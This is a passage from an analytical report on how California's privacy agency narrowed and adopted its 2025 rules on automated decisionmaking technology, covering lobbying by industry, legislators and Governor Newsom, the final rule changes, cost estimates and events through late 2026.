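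CalChamber's Ben Golombek called the discussion, particularly on advertising, "probably the first step in the right direction since this process began". CalChamber and TechNet still wanted the rules to cover only fully automated decisions, and CCIA said the revisions did not go far enough. A speaker for the director of the UC Berkeley Labor Center's technology program asked for a broader definition of ADMT and stronger rights for workers. LAist reported that Nonnecke later raised a concern that companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded" if the agency relied on industry to define risk assessments in practice.

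### The coalition letter of 15 April

Eleven days after the meeting, 28 labor, privacy and civil rights organisations and three academics answered the opponents in an open letter (TechEquity, 2025). The signatories included the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, the ACLU's California lobbying arm, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and EPIC. They argued that the agency should use the "proper democratic authority to protect Californians from privacy harms" that voters had given it.

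They described the legislators' letter as a demand to start from scratch and thought the legislators had misunderstood the agency's mandate. They also objected to the January removal of Vinhcent Le, the board member who had defended the advertising rules in November. And they accused business groups of telling the agency to defer to the Legislature while opposing bills on automated decisions there.

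If that accusation is right, business groups were using deference to the Legislature to avoid regulation altogether. The coalition was less convincing when it called the pressure "anti-democratic", because the 18 legislators had been elected too and public comment exists so that people can object. A better complaint was that the public could not tell from the legislators' letterhead that CalChamber had written the text.

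### Newsom's letter of 23 April

Newsom wrote to the board eight days later. KQED obtained the letter and quoted it in *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* (2025). He warned that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs". He argued that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", and asked for clear guidelines that would let businesses innovate responsibly. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Newsom vs. Privacy Watchdog* (2025), took him to be worried that AI companies would leave the state.

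He also disclosed that his office had been making these points to agency staff "over the last year". The contacts therefore began around spring 2024, months before the agency formally proposed the rules.

Kemp thanked the Governor's office for its "continued engagement" and said the board and staff were still refining the draft and would discuss it on 1 May. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told KQED that it was unfortunate to see industry talking points in a letter from the Governor. He said the agency had broad authority and had written simple rules to encourage transparency. The passages KQED quoted resemble CalChamber's arguments about cost and the agency's mandate, though Newsom had his own reasons to care about the state's technology industry and had made similar arguments when he vetoed SB 1047.

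### The Governor's influence over the board

Newsom could not order the board to change the rules, but he could replace two of its five members at any time. The Governor appoints two members, including the chair, and the Speaker of the Assembly, the Senate Rules Committee and the Attorney General appoint one each. Under Proposition 24, members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

Newsom's appointees in April 2025 were Urban and Worthe, who disagreed about whether to keep the ADMT rules at all. Mactaggart, the most persistent critic, held a seat that Newsom does not fill. Speaker Robert Rivas controlled the seat that changed hands in January and appointed Nonnecke to it, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. Newsom replaced neither of his appointees until after the board had adopted the final rules. In September 2025 he chose Jill Hamer,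 a business executive, to succeed Worthe, as MLex's *Hamer appointed to California privacy agency board* (2025) reported.

The Governor has other ways to influence the board, even when he cannot give it instructions. His Department of Finance reviews the economic analysis of major rules, and on 4 April Worthe complained about the enormous range of outcomes in the department's letter on this package. The Governor also signs the state budget, appoints the head of the Office of Administrative Law, and hears an agency's appeal if that office rejects a rule. A board that expects to need his cooperation therefore has reason to listen to him.

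### Who moved the board

On 2 May, EPIC attributed the weaker draft to pressure from the technology industry, some lawmakers and Newsom. Consumer Watchdog, another advocacy group, listed Mactaggart first among the causes, followed by industry opposition and the letters from the Governor and legislators.

Newsom's public letter came after the board gave its directions on 4 April, so it cannot have influenced them. It could have affected the board's later decisions, because the text still had to return to the board for approval and the questions of workplace profiling, public profiling and work allocation were still open.

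The Governor's office made its private contacts early enough to influence the rules, but there is little evidence that they did. They did not stop staff from bringing forward a broad draft in November 2024. They may have contributed to staff's recommendation in April 2025 to drop behavioral advertising, though the volume of objections from businesses is enough to explain it.

The legislators' letter came before the meeting, but no member cited it in the discussion that produced the cuts. However, members said several times that they did not want to conflict with the Legislature's work on AI, one of the letter's main themes. Business comments and the threat of lawsuits had a more visible influence, since members referred to both repeatedly.

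The board was already likely to narrow the draft somewhat before any of the letters arrived, because several members, including Le, had found it too broad in November. Le's departure may have mattered most for the advertising provision. All four members present on 4 April agreed to drop it, so his vote would not have saved it, but none of them repeated his argument about predatory targeting.

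## The narrowed rules, their adoption and their position in late 2026

Staff brought a rewritten text to the board on 1 May 2025, four weeks after members had asked for cuts. Jennifer Urban, the chair, said that the text moved further towards business than the board had asked and that the agency had "cut to the bone" of what the statute requires, IAPP reported. The board voted 5–0 to publish the text for comment and made no substantive changes afterwards.

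### What changed, and the agency's reasons

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives the official explanation for each change.

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules | Agency's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Replaces human decisionmaking or substantially facilitates it | Replaces or substantially replaces it, meaning without human involvement | Concentrates on a higher-risk use and follows other jurisdictions |
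| Artificial intelligence | Separate definition and duties | No mention | The CCPA can protect personal information in AI without naming it |
| Behavioral advertising | Notice, opt-out, access and risk assessment | Removed; advertising is not a significant decision | Simpler for businesses |
| Extensive profiling of workers, students and public places | Notice, opt-out, access and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, for a narrower set of uses | Concentrates on inferences that people may not expect |
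| Training | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, if the business intends a listed use | Concentrates on some of the highest-risk training |
| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare | Fewer decisions to handle |
| Adverse decisions | Separate notice to the person | No separate notice | Fewer notices; people still receive one before use |
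| ADMT compliance date | No extra time after the rules took effect | 1 January 2027 | Time to build systems for opt-out and access requests |

The agency usually explained a change by saying it would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It did not concede that the draft had exceeded its powers, and it said it might revisit the definitions of ADMT and significant decision later. According to IAPP, board members also wanted references to AI removed from the rules to leave the Legislature room to write a comprehensive AI law.

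Removing the term "artificial intelligence" did not exempt AI from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would escape them by describing their algorithms as AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its answers to the second round of comments, that the ADMT duties apply to any technology, including AI, that makes a significant decision without human involvement.

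In April the board had not settled whether allocating work counts as a significant decision. Under the final rules, it counts only for employees. A rideshare company that treats its drivers as contractors can therefore use an algorithm to match them to trips without triggering the ADMT duties. The duties still apply if an algorithm sets the drivers' pay without human involvement.

One change went against business: the agency deleted an exception in the draft that would have let companies refuse an opt-out when they needed a tool for security, fraud prevention or safety. Several commenters warned that criminals could opt out of the systems meant to catch them. The agency answered that it had intended the exception only for the profiling rules it was now removing, and that a business could still reject a fraudulent opt-out request or offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. The rules also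 let businesses leave trade secrets and certain security information out of their notices and explanations.

### What survived

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must still notify people beforehand, explain the tool's logic and the outcome on request, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies. It may put the notice in the general privacy notice it already gives when collecting information. The notice must now describe how the business will make the decision for someone who opts out.

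The agency cut the risk assessment requirements less than the other ADMT duties. Businesses must still assess the sale or sharing of personal information and most processing of sensitive information. They must also assess the training of technology they intend to use for significant decisions, to verify identity, to recognise faces or emotions, or to profile people by their physical characteristics. The agency dropped the provisions on deepfakes and generative models.

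The workplace and public profiling rules became narrower risk assessment rules. An employer must assess the risks of software that systematically observes workers or applicants to infer traits such as performance, reliability or health. A business must also assess the risks if it infers such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship. A grocery chain that tracks shoppers' phones no longer falls under a specific profiling rule.

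The assessment requirements also became somewhat weaker. The draft prohibited processing whose risks outweighed its benefits, while the final rules describe restricting such processing as the "goal" of an assessment. A business must still weigh risks against benefits, but need not record that analysis in the report that regulators can demand. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) argued that this omission made the rules much less vulnerable to a compelled speech challenge. It also makes it harder for regulators to check whether a business weighed the risks and benefits seriously.

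### A recruiter who reads the scores

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a recruiter reads the scores before deciding whom to hire. Under the draft, the software would have counted as ADMT if the score was a key factor in the recruiter's decision. The employer would then have had to notify applicants, explain the result on request and assess the risks. It would also have had to offer an opt-out unless it provided a human appeal or had tested the tool.

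Under the final rules, an employer's ADMT duties depend on the recruiter's role. To count as human involvement, the recruiter must know how to interpret and use the score, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If the recruiter understands the score, reads the application and can hire a low scorer, the employer has none of the ADMT duties, even if the score strongly influences the recruiter. The employer may still need a risk assessment on another ground, for example if the software handles sensitive information.

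A recruiter who merely approves the scores fails the second part of the test because they have analysed nothing. The software has then substantially replaced human decisionmaking, so the ADMT duties apply. They also apply if the recruiter has no power to depart from the ranking. If the software rejects everyone below a certain score before the recruiter looks, no human is involved in those rejections, even if the recruiter reads the remaining applications carefully.

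Even then, an employer need not offer applicants an opt-out if it provides a human appeal, or if its tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The draft had required employers to evaluate a hiring tool and adopt safeguards before claiming the second exception. The final rules drop those steps, but the exception does not cover a tool that discriminates. Board member Alastair Mactaggart wanted to require only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that tools worked and did not discriminate. Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) reported that the rest of the board and staff resisted.

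### The second comment period

The public had from 9 May to 2 June 2025 to comment on the new text. Mactaggart wanted a longer period, but the agency had to submit the package by November or restart the formal process.

EPIC, Consumer Reports and Consumer Watchdog objected that nominal human review would let employers escape the rules. Commenters said businesses had used this strategy to get around New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. Others asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time".

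The California Privacy Protection Agency declined to add those words, saying that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It also denied that businesses could "self-certify" to avoid the rules, since a business that used ADMT without following them would be breaking the law.

The first answer helps applicants because it is an official statement that a glance at each file is not enough. But that statement appears in the agency's explanation, not in the regulation, which sets no minimum review time. The second answer is correct about the law, but the employer initially decides whether its recruiters meet the test, so a violation could be hard to discover.

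Business commenters, by contrast, wanted the same test loosened. Some found "relevant" information too vague and proposed requiring only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs, not that they review each one. The agency refused, though it said that reviewers need not examine *all* information. It also rejected another request to cover only fully automated systems. One commenter worried about AI agents that carry out routine business tasks. The agency replied that the duties apply if a business uses such an agent as ADMT for a significant decision.

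Businesses did win a clarification on profiling. Under the May text, ADMT "includes profiling", which some feared would cover tools that personalise a website. The agency added that profiling counts as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking.

### How much the changes saved

Staff estimated that the May revisions cut the package's first-year cost by 64%, from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion. The cost of the ADMT rules fell by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million, according to figures in LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*.

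The ADMT saving comes almost entirely from a lower assumption about how many businesses the rules would cover. The original assessment had in effect used 58% of the businesses under the CCPA, the average of its three scenarios. The California Privacy Protection Agency now assumed 10%, or 5,233 businesses, based on its "knowledge and expertise". Replacing 58% with 10% produces the 83% cut, with the cost per business unchanged at about $27,000. The narrower rules surely cover fewer businesses, but the agency had no survey showing how many. LAist reported that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, but that is true only if the original rules covered every business under the CCPA.

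Changes to the ADMT rules account for roughly $690 million of the $2.25 billion first-year saving. The agency's figures imply that changes to risk assessments and to the existing CCPA rules together saved less than $100 million. The remaining $1.5 billion or so, about two-thirds of the total, comes from changes to cybersecurity audits.

The audit saving had three causes, only one of which was a reduction in what the audits required. The agency removed some documentation and reporting requirements, which it expected to cut the hours needed by 25%. It also phased in the audits, with first reports due in April 2028, 2029 or 2030 depending on a business's revenue, which moved spending out of the first year. Finally, it changed the baseline by assuming that every business follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, because existing law requires reasonable security. It therefore applied to all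 businesses a 30% reduction in hours that it had previously applied only to those with such a framework.

The agency did not publish a dollar figure for the baseline change, but its percentages show that the effect could be large. Suppose the first estimate treated a business as having no framework and needing 100 hours for its audit. The lighter requirements reduce that to 75 hours, and the new baseline reduces it further to about 53. Nearly half of the apparent saving comes from correcting the estimate rather than from the rule changes.

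Over ten years, the projected cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* rounded the earlier figure to $10 billion. The ten-year comparison is fairer than the first-year one because it includes most of the audit costs that the agency postponed, but it still reflects the baseline change. Audits account for 71% of the $4.8 billion and the ADMT rules for 9%, or $448 million.

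The agency's other revised forecasts are harder to believe. It raised the estimated ten-year benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion, although it had weakened and delayed the audits that were supposed to produce most of them. Estimated benefits in the tenth year rose by 67%, from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, which is almost exactly one more year of growth at the 66% rate that Genest and Williams, CalChamber's consultants, had shown the agency miscalculated for corporate data breaches. Most likely, the ten-year period now ends a year later and the agency never corrected the error. Its estimate of first-year job losses fell only from 98,000 to 92,000, even though direct costs had fallen by nearly two-thirds.

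### The vote of 24 July and the reactions

The board adopted the rules 5–0 on 24 July 2025, as Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval* reported. Mactaggart, who had cast the only vote against starting the formal process, supported their adoption.

CalChamber said that the board had "seemingly ignored some 400 pages of public comments" and the suggestions of Newsom and "some two dozen legislators". (Eighteen had signed the February letter.) It also called the economic analysis "paper-thin". CCIA later said that the agency had adopted many of its suggestions.

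CCIA's account fits the changes better. The agency granted most of CalChamber's main requests on ADMT, but it kept the advance notice and risk assessments for some training and gave businesses less time to comply than CalChamber wanted. CalChamber's complaint is more accurate about the second comment period, which produced no substantive change.

Newsom's letter also undercuts the complaint. He wrote in April that he was "pleased to learn" the board had told staff to narrow the ADMT rules, according to Privacy World.

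### From approval to the January 2027 deadline

The Office of Administrative Law approved the package on 23 September 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT provisions and until 31 December 2027 to assess risky processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. They must send the agency their first annual summary by 1 April 2028.

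On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and restricted how employers could rely on them. He objected mainly that the bill was too broad. He also wanted to see how far the agency's newly completed rules addressed the problem before the state passed another law, although business groups and legislators had urged the agency to leave AI policy to elected officials. The rules could not fill the whole gap, because the bill also covered tools that assist human decisions without replacing them.

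Federal officials have also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state regulation, and a challenge to California's rules would have to account for their text, which regulates personal information and never mentions AI.

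On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) described the ADMT rules as due to apply on 1 January. Neither Congress nor the courts had stopped them by then, so none of the lawsuits Mactaggart had predicted had blocked them, though a case could still have been pending. The Legislature had not displaced them either. Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills had passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

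On 4 December 2026 the agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy, opened formal comment on new rules for opt-out preference signals (CalPrivacy, 2026). These signals are browser or device settings that tell websites not to sell or share a person's information. They do not opt the person out of ADMT.

Colorado's ADMT law, SB 26-189, also applies from 1 January 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 AI act that the state never put into effect. The new law appears to cover tools that materially influence a person's decision as well as tools that make the decision alone. If so, an employer whose recruiter carefully weighs a software score could have duties to applicants in Colorado but no ADMT duties in California.
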